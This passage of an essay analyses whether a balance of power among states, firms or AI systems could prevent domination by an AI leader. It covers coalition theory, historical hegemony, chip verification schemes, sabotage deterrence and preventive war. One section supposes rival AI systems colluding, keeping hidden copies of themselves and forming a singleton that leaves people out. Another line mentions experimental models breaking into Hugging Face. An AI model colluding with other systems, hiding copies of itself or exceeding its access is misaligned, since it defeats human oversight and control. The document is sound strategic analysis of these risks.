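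Walt's version describes governments' choices better, but it gives less reason to expect that states will stop a single actor from dominating. A state that fears its neighbour may ally with a distant leader and help that leader dominate everyone. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore counts an alliance as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might dominate the whole system. By that standard, Japan is not balancing when worry about China leads it to work with the United States, the leader in AI. A leader that seems restrained might never face a coalition, which would be dangerous if it abandoned its restraint after becoming too strong to stop.

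### Whom a balance protects

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose worked out which states a balance of this kind protects. In their theory, a group with more than half of all resources can take everything from the others. A state is essential if it can turn some losing group into a winning one by joining it.

Suppose four states have 40, 35, 20 and 5 percent. Any two of the three largest have more than half, so each of the three is essential, and the state with 20 percent is as useful an ally as the one with 40. But the smallest state cannot turn any losing group into a winning one, so the others can divide it up without losing an ally they might need later. The theory predicts that they will, which resembles what happened to Poland.

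A small change in the other states' shares can save the smallest state. If the shares are 45, 35, 15 and 5 percent, the two middle states together hold exactly half, so they need the smallest state for a majority.

The theory also implies, oddly, that a leader with exactly half the total power produces a stalemate. If three states have shares of 50, 30 and 20, neither the leader nor the other two together can defeat the other side. Either weaker state could join the leader against the other, but any gain would give the leader more than half and let it take the rest, so neither should want to help it. A threatened state might even give some of its resources to the largest power, to bring it up to exactly half and create this stalemate. In practice, nobody can measure power precisely enough to stop at that point.

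Most holders of open-weight models are inessential in this sense. A firm with a downloaded model and 100 accelerators adds almost nothing to a coalition of great powers, so a balance among those powers does not protect it. But the theory treats power as a single number, which understates the importance of anyone who controls something the others can't replace. The Netherlands has few AI chips, but a coalition with 60 percent of the world's chips might lose a long contest if the Dutch company ASML refused to sell it the machines to make more. That makes the Netherlands essential until somebody else learns to build those machines.

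### Balancing outside modern Europe

Waltz wrote that hegemony (dominance by one state) has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where balance-of-power theory originated. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory elsewhere, in eight case studies covering more than two thousand years. The book by Kaufman and colleagues presents the same studies at length. Two of the studies deal with Rome, and the table combines them.

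| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated until the Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BCE | An alliance of Greek cities kept Persia out of mainland Greece |
| The Mediterranean and Rome | Around 200 BCE and after | Greek states asked Rome for help against their neighbours, and Rome came to rule them all |
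| Northern India | 600–232 BCE | One kingdom, Magadha, absorbed its rivals and became the Maurya empire |
| China | Until 221 BCE | Qin conquered its six main rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain replaced them |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China led for most of the period, and its neighbours mostly accepted this |

In these cases, Kaufman and colleagues write, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They also looked for signs that states had tried to balance, since a leader might have won despite such efforts, and found that states often had. The repeated hegemony still counts heavily against the claim that balancing normally prevents domination.

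The editors chose these systems partly because few scholars of international relations knew them, so eight studies cannot give a precise rate of failure. They also classed a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, and many such states faced strong enemies beyond the system's edges, as Rome did with the Parthians, whom it never conquered. Domination also did not always last, as Assyria's fall shows. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot be reconciled with the evidence. It allows that a weak version might be, but only by separating Waltz's mechanisms from his prediction about how systems end up. On this view, states may well try to balance against a strong power, but a balance of power need not result.

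One factor that Kaufman and colleagues examine, the arrival of new powers from outside, matters a lot for AI. Russia and later the United States helped to stop would-be rulers of Europe, and neither had belonged to the original circle of European powers. In a contest for the whole world, there are no outside powers to help, although open release of AI models might create new competitors within it.

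The other is administration. Empires often stopped growing because their rulers could not send messages, collect taxes and supervise officials over a larger area. AI could do much of this work, so a future conqueror might not face the limits that stopped earlier ones. If historical systems often ended in domination even with slow messengers and disloyal governors, we should be wary of relying on coalitions alone to prevent it.

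### Why balancers come late, or not at all

In the mid-fourth century BCE, seven large states shared most of China. In 356 BCE, one of them, Qin, began far-reaching reforms that rewarded soldiers for success in battle and brought households under closer control. Its rivals had reasons to copy these methods, but stronger central government threatened their nobles. Kaufman and colleagues point out that powerful people at home usually resist such reforms, which slows internal balancing.

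Qin's rivals formed alliances against it, and one of these forced it to return some territory in 296 BCE. But they also fought each other, and in 284 BCE several of them joined Qin in attacking Qi, the other leading power, which never fully recovered. Victoria Hui, who wrote the study of China, emphasises that a rising state can divide its opponents by offering some of them a separate deal and bribing officials in others. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another, ending with Qi, which had stood by while the other five fell.

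Free riding is part of the reason weaker states can fail to unite against a leader. Suppose domination by the leader would cost each of four weaker states 10 billion dollars, and each can spend 3 billion to reduce the chance of it by 20 percentage points. The reduction is worth 8 billion to the four together but only 2 billion to the state that pays for it. Each therefore prefers to let the others pay, although all four would be better off if all contributed.

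A neighbour of the leader has more reason to oppose it, because the neighbour will probably be attacked first. Distant states can wait and leave the neighbours to oppose the leader. Distance offers much less protection from cyberattacks or from a fast-growing rival economy, so in a contest over AI no state may feel that it has to act before the others. The states might all become afraid at once, or they might all wait.

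States may also disagree about which power is the danger. The Greek states that called in Rome had good reason to fear Macedon and the Seleucid empire, which were closer. A country that helps China develop AI in order to limit American power could likewise end up strengthening the next leader.

Joining the stronger side can look attractive too. In the example with shares of 45, 30 and 25, suppose the weakest state helps the leader defeat the middle one, and the two divide the middle state's resources in proportion to their own. The weakest state's share rises from 25 percent to 36, but its partner now has 64 percent and there is no other state left to ally with. A short-sighted or frightened government may still accept, because the gain is immediate and the danger depends on what the partner does later.

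### Coalitions that win and then shrink

The two weaker states would have a similar problem if they defeated the leader. Once the state with 45 percent was gone, the one with 30 could turn on the one with 25.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each person has a certain amount of power. A group within a coalition can remove the other members if it has more than half of the coalition's power, and anyone removed never returns. Everybody wants to stay in and would rather share control with fewer people. Nobody can make binding promises, but everybody can foresee what will happen next. A coalition is self-enforcing if no group within it could remove the others and then be safe from further removals.

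Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two together have more than half of the total, so they could remove the third. But the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. The weaker person in every pair foresees this and refuses to join, so no one is removed. With powers of 3, 4 and 10, the strongest alone has more than half of the total and removes both of the others.

If a person with power 10 joins the original three, the three hold 12 of the total 22. They can remove the newcomer and still hold together afterwards, so they do. The most powerful individual loses everything. Balancing keeps the weaker ones safe in this case because they also restrain each other.

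Such coalitions are fragile. If the weakest member of a coalition with powers of 3, 4 and 5 dies, the strongest removes the other. If a person with a power of 2 joins, the other three have no reason to keep them. A change in relative power can also break up the coalition, because it lasts only while the strongest member has less power than the other two combined. If the strongest member's power grows 15 percent a year faster than theirs, it passes their combined power after about two and a half years.

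Making people harder to remove does not always protect more of them. Suppose the three members of a coalition have power 3, 4 and 5, and removing someone takes more than two thirds of a coalition's power. The members with 4 and 5 can trust each other, because neither has enough power to remove the other. Together they have three quarters of the total, so they can safely remove the member with 3. A strong defence can therefore help a small group cooperate against everyone else.

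Davidson describes the same problem in his Forethought essay on whether a country could outgrow the world. He imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can eventually make the other 49 economically irrelevant. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start excluding others.

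Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's reasoning suggests a different outcome. If people have nearly equal power, the only self-enforcing groups have 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63 members, each size being one more than twice the last. A group of three holds together for the reason already given. A group of four, five or six does not, because three of its members can remove the rest and be safe. A group of seven does, because removing anyone would take at least four members, and no group of four, five or six would last. A coalition of 51 would therefore shrink to 31. Its members should foresee this and form a coalition of 63 instead, which holds but still excludes the other 37 people.

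Real politicians often lack this foresight. After Lenin's death, Stalin worked with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. He had all four killed by 1940. Removal is also permanent in the model, but countries that a bloc excludes from trade would keep their factories and weapons, and could copy the bloc's technology.

Davidson gives four reasons why the fear of later exclusion might not stop the first coalition. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within the coalition could use as a reason to break away. AI might let them make commitments they could not break. Or the coalition might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from abandoning the other half. He finds ideology and government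 power especially convincing.

The Greeks who fought Persia give some reason to doubt that shared loyalties are enough. Many of them formed a league under Athenian leadership in 478 BCE to continue the war. When Naxos tried to leave several years later, Athens forced it back in, and by 454 BCE the league's treasury had moved to Athens. A government can hold a country together, but that doesn't settle who controls it.

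### Blocs, mergers and bargains between AI systems

Balancing is common in strategy games such as Civilization. More land supports more people, who produce more science and soldiers, who conquer more land, so a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually keeps getting further ahead. Human opponents foresee this and tend to combine against the leader early. If several companies or AI systems reached very high capability at about the same time, they would presumably foresee it too. A leader able to defeat any one of them might still be unable to defeat four together.

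This is a reasonable argument against a single winner in a close race, but joining forces against a leader is easier in the games than it would be in reality. Players can talk to everyone instantly and usually care about little except winning. Companies have customers and investors, and may gain more from dealing with the leader than from opposing it. For example, xAI rents a whole data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Many of these games also end with two evenly matched camps in constant war, which would preserve several powers but do terrible harm.

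The present distribution of chips also makes it harder to balance against the leader. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, three times as much as everyone else combined, so no foreign coalition could match it in computing power. Foreign states would have to rely on other strengths, such as their factories, markets and the supplies that American chipmakers need. Computing power looks more evenly spread if we count American companies separately, unless the government brings them under one command.

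A bloc led by the United States could be either kind of coalition. A country that fears Chinese domination would see it as a balancing alliance, while a country outside the bloc may see something more like Davidson's 51. The bloc already has the half of world output that it would need to outgrow everyone else, but America's allies would have to consider whether the United States would still need them afterwards. Suppose the United States produces 25 percent of world output and its allies 30. If American output grew by a little more than a fifth relative to theirs, the United States would be the larger part of the bloc and could do without them. The allies would be much safer if they obtained data centres on their own territory, or permanent copies of the best models, before they helped to exclude anyone. ASML and TSMC give them a strong bargaining position now, but they could lose it if American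 AI made it possible to replace both companies.

Developers can combine more completely than states usually do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building highly capable AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Joining the leader could end a dangerous race, but it would also remove one of the leader's rivals.

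Even mergers meant to keep up with a leader reduce the number of independent developers. Suppose five developers have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the relevant resources. If the second and third merge, they take the lead with 45 percent. The old leader might respond by merging with the fourth, which also gives it 45 percent. These two defensive mergers leave three developers, and the smallest can give either of the others a majority by joining it. A merger is also much closer to a permanent transfer of power than a military alliance is, because an ally can leave with its army, while a company that has merged its chips, staff and models into another usually cannot take them back.

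AI systems with different goals might also make a deal to avoid a fight. Suppose two systems control resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and the stronger system has a 60 percent chance of taking what is left. On average, war would give the stronger system 48 and its rival 32. Both would do better under any agreement that gives the stronger system between 48 and 68 and its rival the rest. AI systems might trust such a deal more easily than governments would if they could inspect one another's code, or jointly build a successor designed to carry it out. But reading a program's code may not reveal what it will do, and either system could keep a hidden copy of itself outside the agreement.

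A successful bargain between rival AI systems could preserve a division of resources while ending any real competition. If their joint successor controlled enough of the world, it would be a singleton. People who had hoped the rival systems would restrain each other could be left out of the bargain.

### Hidden strength and speed

A coalition has to recognise the leader, agree on what to do and act before the leader becomes stronger than all the others combined. The European powers were slow to unite against Napoleon even when everyone could see the danger. He defeated Austria and Russia in 1805, Prussia in 1806 and Austria again in 1809. All three did not fight him together until 1813, with British support. They could still win after this delay because his earlier victories had not made him unbeatable.

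The table shows how long a coalition would have if the leader's strength kept doubling relative to everyone else's combined.

| Relative strength doubles every | Leader starts with 30% | Leader starts with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29 months | 14 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 month | 37 days | 18 days |

A coalition that needs six months to negotiate and act succeeds in both cases if doubling takes two years. If doubling takes six months, the coalition barely succeeds against the leader that starts with 30 percent and fails in the other case. If doubling takes one month, it fails in both cases.

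The columns also show the danger of secrecy. If rivals think the leader has 30 percent when it really has 40, they have about half as much time as they expect. Download counts and public benchmarks would not reveal a secret model. Rivals might also make the opposite error and form a coalition against a company that has only exaggerated its progress to impress investors.

AI could speed up some of the coalition's work, such as collecting evidence and drafting an agreement. Governments could also agree in advance on what would make them act, as allies do when they promise to defend one another. But officials still have to believe the evidence and accept the sacrifices involved. A coalition could easily contain a leader that pulls ahead over several years, but a leader that does so in two months would probably face one only if it already existed.

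### Could verification keep a balance?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using the chips themselves to reassure rivals. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which could prove what the chip had been doing and, in some versions, block forbidden work. States would not have to reveal everything they ran. Aarne and Petrie describe several promises that such hardware, sometimes with other measures, could support:

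| Promise | How states could keep it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training | Chips check model size, data or computing power | Better algorithms still produce better models |
| Limit total computing power | Inspectors track chips from the factory | Some states use the same chips more efficiently |
| Limit capability | Independent tests before a model runs | A developer might cheat on the tests |
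| Share leading models | Other states run them on their own secure chips | Chips cannot easily enforce sharing without a trusted go-between |
| Give rivals a veto | Each bloc can withhold licences that the others' chips need | A bloc could misuse the power to switch chips off |
| Develop together | All frontier work moves to one international project | States would have to give up their own projects |

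Sharing and vetoes would help most with balancing. A follower that could privately run the leader's latest model on chips the leader could not switch off would lose much less from being behind. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use a veto rarely. Its main value would be to give a lagging state enough bargaining power to make the leader slow down or share.

A broader promise would require a leader to give up much of its advantage, so it would prefer to promise only that its AI would not threaten other states' independence. Followers have reason to ask for more, and to ask early, because if they accept the narrower promise and the leader keeps growing, they will have far less influence when somebody invents a weapon that the promise did not cover. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of promise radical and speculative, but a leader unsure of staying ahead might make one as insurance.

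Inspectors would catch large frauds more easily than small ones. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in a thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a manufacturer secretly weakened 1,000 devices, that test alone would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. It would almost certainly catch at least one of 10,000, but a single weakened device would have only a 0.1 percent chance of being caught. Random testing therefore protects better against a state's large secret training run, which would need thousands of compromised chips, than against the theft of a model's weights, which might need only one.

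Installing the hardware would take time. The world's AI computing power has roughly tripled each year. If that pace continued and every new chip had the second processor starting today, chips without it would still provide a third of all computing power after one year and 11 percent after two. States would have to register the old chips or inspect them in other ways.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he wants governments to keep the option of a halt. A balance of power would need much of the same monitoring as a halt. States may hide chips in military sites or refuse to admit inspectors, and smugglers leave no records. Once a model exists, its owner can't prove that it has deleted every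 copy.

Better algorithms are the hardest of these problems to contain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model that could upset the balance takes 100,000 chips to train today. 100 chips would be enough in about six years at the slower rate, and in less than two at the faster rate. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres, but they could not find every room with 100 chips in it.

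Open weights make Barnett's task harder because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. They matter less for an agreement meant only to keep the major powers equal, since every side can download the same model. Such an agreement could leave small holders alone and concentrate on large clusters and secret models, as long as getting ahead still required a great many chips.

In the strictest version that Aarne and Petrie consider, the chips enforce a shared set of rules, and every change needs cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states. No state could leave suddenly, because it would first have to build new chips without the restrictions, which would give the others time to react. This is close to the unbreakable commitment that Davidson's coalition needs.

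The risks depend heavily on how many states must sign a change to the rules. If a simple majority were enough, 51 states could rewrite the rules to disable the chips of the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Requiring every major state's signature prevents this but lets any one of them block fixes to the rules. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could refuse to sign any change to the rules and keep everyone else bound by them while it pulled ahead.

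## Deterrence, sabotage and preventive war

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a great power to protect it from a determined invader. Now it needs only a second-strike force, meaning a few nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, because an invader could win every battle and still lose several cities. Second-strike forces are the main reason to think that a state could keep its independence even if it fell far behind in AI and found no coalition to join.

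In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He says a crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the stronger one. His example is Kim Jong Un, who probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

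A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over a rival's growing share of world output. Second-strike forces therefore help a state survive but do not stop the economic gap from widening. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the others depend on an ally's weapons or on nobody wanting to attack them.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could remove the protection states get from being able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. It might find submarines hidden in the ocean, locate every mobile missile launcher, or make an effective missile defence. Others fear that it could disable the command systems a government uses to order a launch.

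Fearon thinks that states could counter all of these. A disarming strike has to destroy almost everything at once. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of a state's 50 hidden launchers has only a 61 percent chance of destroying all of them. With 200 launchers, the chance falls to 13 percent. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

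Breaking into the command system looks more promising, because one success could stop every launcher from firing. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States can also disconnect more of their command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.

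Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A government could also smuggle small bombs into a rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If submarines could no longer hide in the ocean, the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

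This is convincing if the leader is a few months or years ahead, but less so if it is effectively decades ahead, because its target might not notice the danger in time to build countermeasures. But the leader would still need time to build sensors and interceptors, and a rival might see them. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

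The countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands. Rendall and colleagues point out that a weaker state losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make governments launch sooner in a crisis. Nuclear deterrence could therefore survive one state gaining a large lead in AI but become more likely to fail by accident.

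### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues describe another kind of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one great power tried to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project to avoid facing either a state that could dictate to them or an AI that nobody controlled. If every state expected sabotage, none would make the attempt.

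A state trying to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance would start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. It could go on to missile strikes or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major AI powers already face this threat of sabotage, whether or not they have recognised it. This is true only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance in time and stop it, and if the sabotaged state then holds back from a wider war.

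### Detecting a bid for dominance

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and satellites can find large data centres. But in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage points out that even knowing exactly where the chips are would not reveal who controls them or what they are computing.

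Most alarms about a rival's bid for dominance could be false. Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance of making a bid in any year. Spies detect 90 percent of real bids, but they also raise an alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. Only about 15 percent of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no bid, and might hit a data centre that only ran chatbots.

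Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives each side a way to demand inspections from the other. An AI inspector could examine a project's code and report only whether it broke the rules, though they call such inspectors speculative. But a state has little reason to admit inspectors until it believes the threat, and the threat is hard to believe while rivals cannot tell which projects to attack.

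### Stopping the project

The case that states could attack a rival's AI project is stronger. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and that the project would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. They could also interfere with training runs and hide it, since runs often go wrong for innocent reasons.

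Karl Mueller, who wrote the Perry World House chapter on preventing attacks against AI projects, agrees that an AI industry has many weak points. Protecting most of them may achieve little, because an attacker can target one that is still exposed.

Damaging a project is much easier than stopping it permanently. Suppose rivals must carry out a successful attack every three months to stop a project from advancing, and each attack has an 80 percent chance of success. They would have a 41 percent chance of holding it back for a year and an 11 percent chance for two and a half years. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

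Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They want it to give states time and a reason to agree on inspections. That aim is more realistic than preventing dangerous projects permanently, especially if better algorithms eventually let one fit into a small room.

### What the victim does next

To keep sabotage from starting a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to make clear in advance how they would respond to a destabilising project, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They also want large data centres to be far from cities.

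But they also recommend secret attacks, and secrecy weakens deterrence. A developer that blames a failed training run on a software fault will fix the fault and try again. It has to discover the sabotage to learn that its rivals will not tolerate the project, and the discovery also gives it a reason to retaliate.

Mueller argues that the leader may find it hard to deter sabotage. If it retaliates by wrecking the attacker's AI industry, the lagging state may still think this a good trade, because the leader would lose more. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse, such as an attack on other targets, and its rival may not believe the threat. The leader's nuclear weapons would probably discourage a missile campaign against its whole AI industry, but hardly anyone would expect it to start a nuclear war over one corrupted training run. Small attacks are therefore fairly safe for the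 saboteur but may only delay the project, while an attack large enough to end it could start a war.

The leader's attempts to protect itself would weaken the arrangement further. Mueller lists stronger defences, concealment and spare capacity among the ways to discourage attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the Americans and Soviets agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, because the deterrence they propose depends on the leader staying vulnerable. The leader may refuse if it thinks its rivals could attack a harmless project by mistake.

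A lagging state may not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies do the pioneering work, steal the results and try to make better use of them. Sabotage would then damage work that China hoped to copy.

The threat of sabotage seems a plausible way to slow an open race between two powers that need enormous data centres. The threat is much less reliable against a secret project or one that could finish between attacks.

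### Why a declining state might fight

Sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger is a small version of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars are puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful deal should be better for both. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that the two sides may fail to reach such a deal because the rising state cannot commit to keeping it. That state can promise generous terms today, but it will be able to demand better ones for itself once it is stronger.

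Suppose A, the rising state, and B divide benefits worth 100 a year. Both value each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's, so the whole future is worth 1,000. If they fought today, A would have a 40 percent chance of winning. The winner would take all the benefits from then on, and B would lose 100 through the fighting itself. B can therefore expect 500 from fighting now, which is 60 percent of 1,000, minus the 100 lost in the fighting.

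If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. From next year, A will offer only as much as B could expect from a war at that point. If A's chance of winning has jumped to 80 percent by then, a war would be worth 100 to B, or 90 in today's terms, so waiting is worth at most 190.

| A's chance of winning next year | Most that B can get by waiting | B's value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
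| 45% | 505 | 500 |
| 60% | 370 | 500 |
| 80% | 190 | 500 |

In general, B attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and next year, δ is the weight on next year's benefits (0.9 in the example), and c is B's cost of war, measured in years of benefits. With these numbers, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise from 40 percent to more than about 46 percent.

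The speed of the change matters more than its total size. If A's chance rose from 40 to 80 percent in eight yearly steps of 5 points, B would never have a reason to fight. A would have to leave B 95 of the 100 in the first year, but it could take more each year as it grew stronger, until B received only 10 a year. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power also explain surprise attacks and wars over things that affect later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights. A fast takeoff would combine the eight steps into one, leaving the leader no time to make enough concessions.

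Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack a rising rival because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. Others could therefore still have a reason to attack a leader in AI that had convinced everyone it would never attack.

The leader could reduce the danger by growing more slowly or by giving away some of its new strength. European powers used to compensate one another with territory, as when they partitioned Poland. An AI leader could give its rivals chips or copies of its best model. Publishing the model's weights would be an unusually credible concession because the leader could not take them back. But rivals would still lack the leader's chips and any better model it kept secret.

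Powell also describes a reason to fight that does not require a shift in power. If deterring a rival costs 12 a year forever, the total comes to 120 with the same 90 percent weighting. A war that would end the threat at an expected cost of 100 might then look cheaper. This reasoning could appeal to a government that expected to watch dozens of foreign AI projects indefinitely.

### Would nuclear powers really do this?

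Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The nuclear age has been different. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

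Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They also think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, although they quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he takes the stakes seriously. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island has chip factories and its status is disputed.

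*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 theory to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war before any state develops it is significant, mainly because states cannot commit to future restraint. That seems right about why a state would want to attack, but the nuclear record suggests that fear of retaliation often outweighs this motive.

### Guessing who is stronger

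The example with A and B assumes that both know A's chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI will make that chance hard to know, because governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

Suppose each side believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, and each would suffer war losses worth 5 percent of what they are fighting over. Each would demand at least 55 percent to keep the peace, so no division could satisfy both.

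Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Fearon explains that Japan had better intelligence but could not use it to change Russian minds. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia counter it. A state with secret access to its rival's networks would have the same problem, since proving it had access would let the rival shut it out.

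Such weapons might also give an advantage to whoever attacked first. Suppose A would have a 70 percent chance of winning if it struck first but only 40 percent if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. A would then prefer attacking to any deal that gave it less than 60 percent of the prize, and B to any deal that gave it less than 50 percent. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so again no deal could satisfy both. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, but even a smaller first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept.

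Uncertainty could sometimes discourage an attack. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon notes that if both sides suspect hidden intruders in their own military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work. The situation is dangerous when a state thinks its rival's systems may be compromised but trusts its own.

### Many holders, and some with no territory

Most deterrence theory developed around two superpowers that could locate each other. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes today's nuclear order, which has three leading powers, as more volatile. If many more states could sabotage AI projects, a real bid for dominance would be more likely to meet resistance, but so would a harmless project. Suppose each of ten states has an independent 5 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that a project is a bid for dominance. The chance that at least one of them makes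 this mistake in a given year is about 40 percent, and one such mistake would be enough to start a crisis.

Knowing whom to punish would also be harder. Suppose a hundred groups could have carried out an attack, and investigators narrow the list to five equally likely suspects. Retaliation against any one would hit an innocent party 80 percent of the time. A third party could also sabotage one great power in the hope that it would blame another. Sometimes nobody will have ordered the attack, as when OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face.

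If a group would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 if its victim identified and punished it, the threat of punishment deters it only when the chance of being punished is above 20 percent. Mueller adds that even a strong defence may not discourage attacks that cost almost nothing to attempt.

States can't deter a group with no territory by threatening its cities. They can sometimes punish its hosts, as the United States did when it invaded Afghanistan after al-Qaeda's attacks in 2001. But a group that runs AI on rented chips in several countries, or on its own laptops, may not need a host. Some groups are also not afraid of punishment. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, even though Japan had the death penalty.

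Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other unpredictable actors rather than rely on deterring them. States would do this by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium, though the comparison fits training a frontier model better than running a small one.

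Fearon worries more about terrorism than about an AI leader conquering nuclear states. He thinks that if AI let anyone make a deadly, highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. The United States and China share an interest in preventing that, as the superpowers did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But research on diseases has enormous legitimate benefits, and inspectors would struggle to tell which work was dangerous.

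Open weights would also take away the option of sabotage. A state can attack the data centre where a rival is training a model, but it cannot attack every copy downloaded after release. Governments that feared a particular release would have to act before it happened, when they would know least about what the model could do.

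## Concentration inside each power and the loss of human influence

Nuclear weapons can protect a government from foreign armies, but they don't protect citizens from their own government. Kim Jong Un still needs guards, soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI could do their work, a country might keep its independence while its people lost whatever influence they had over their rulers. This could happen in every major power at once without visibly changing the balance among them.

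### Seizing a state without soldiers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

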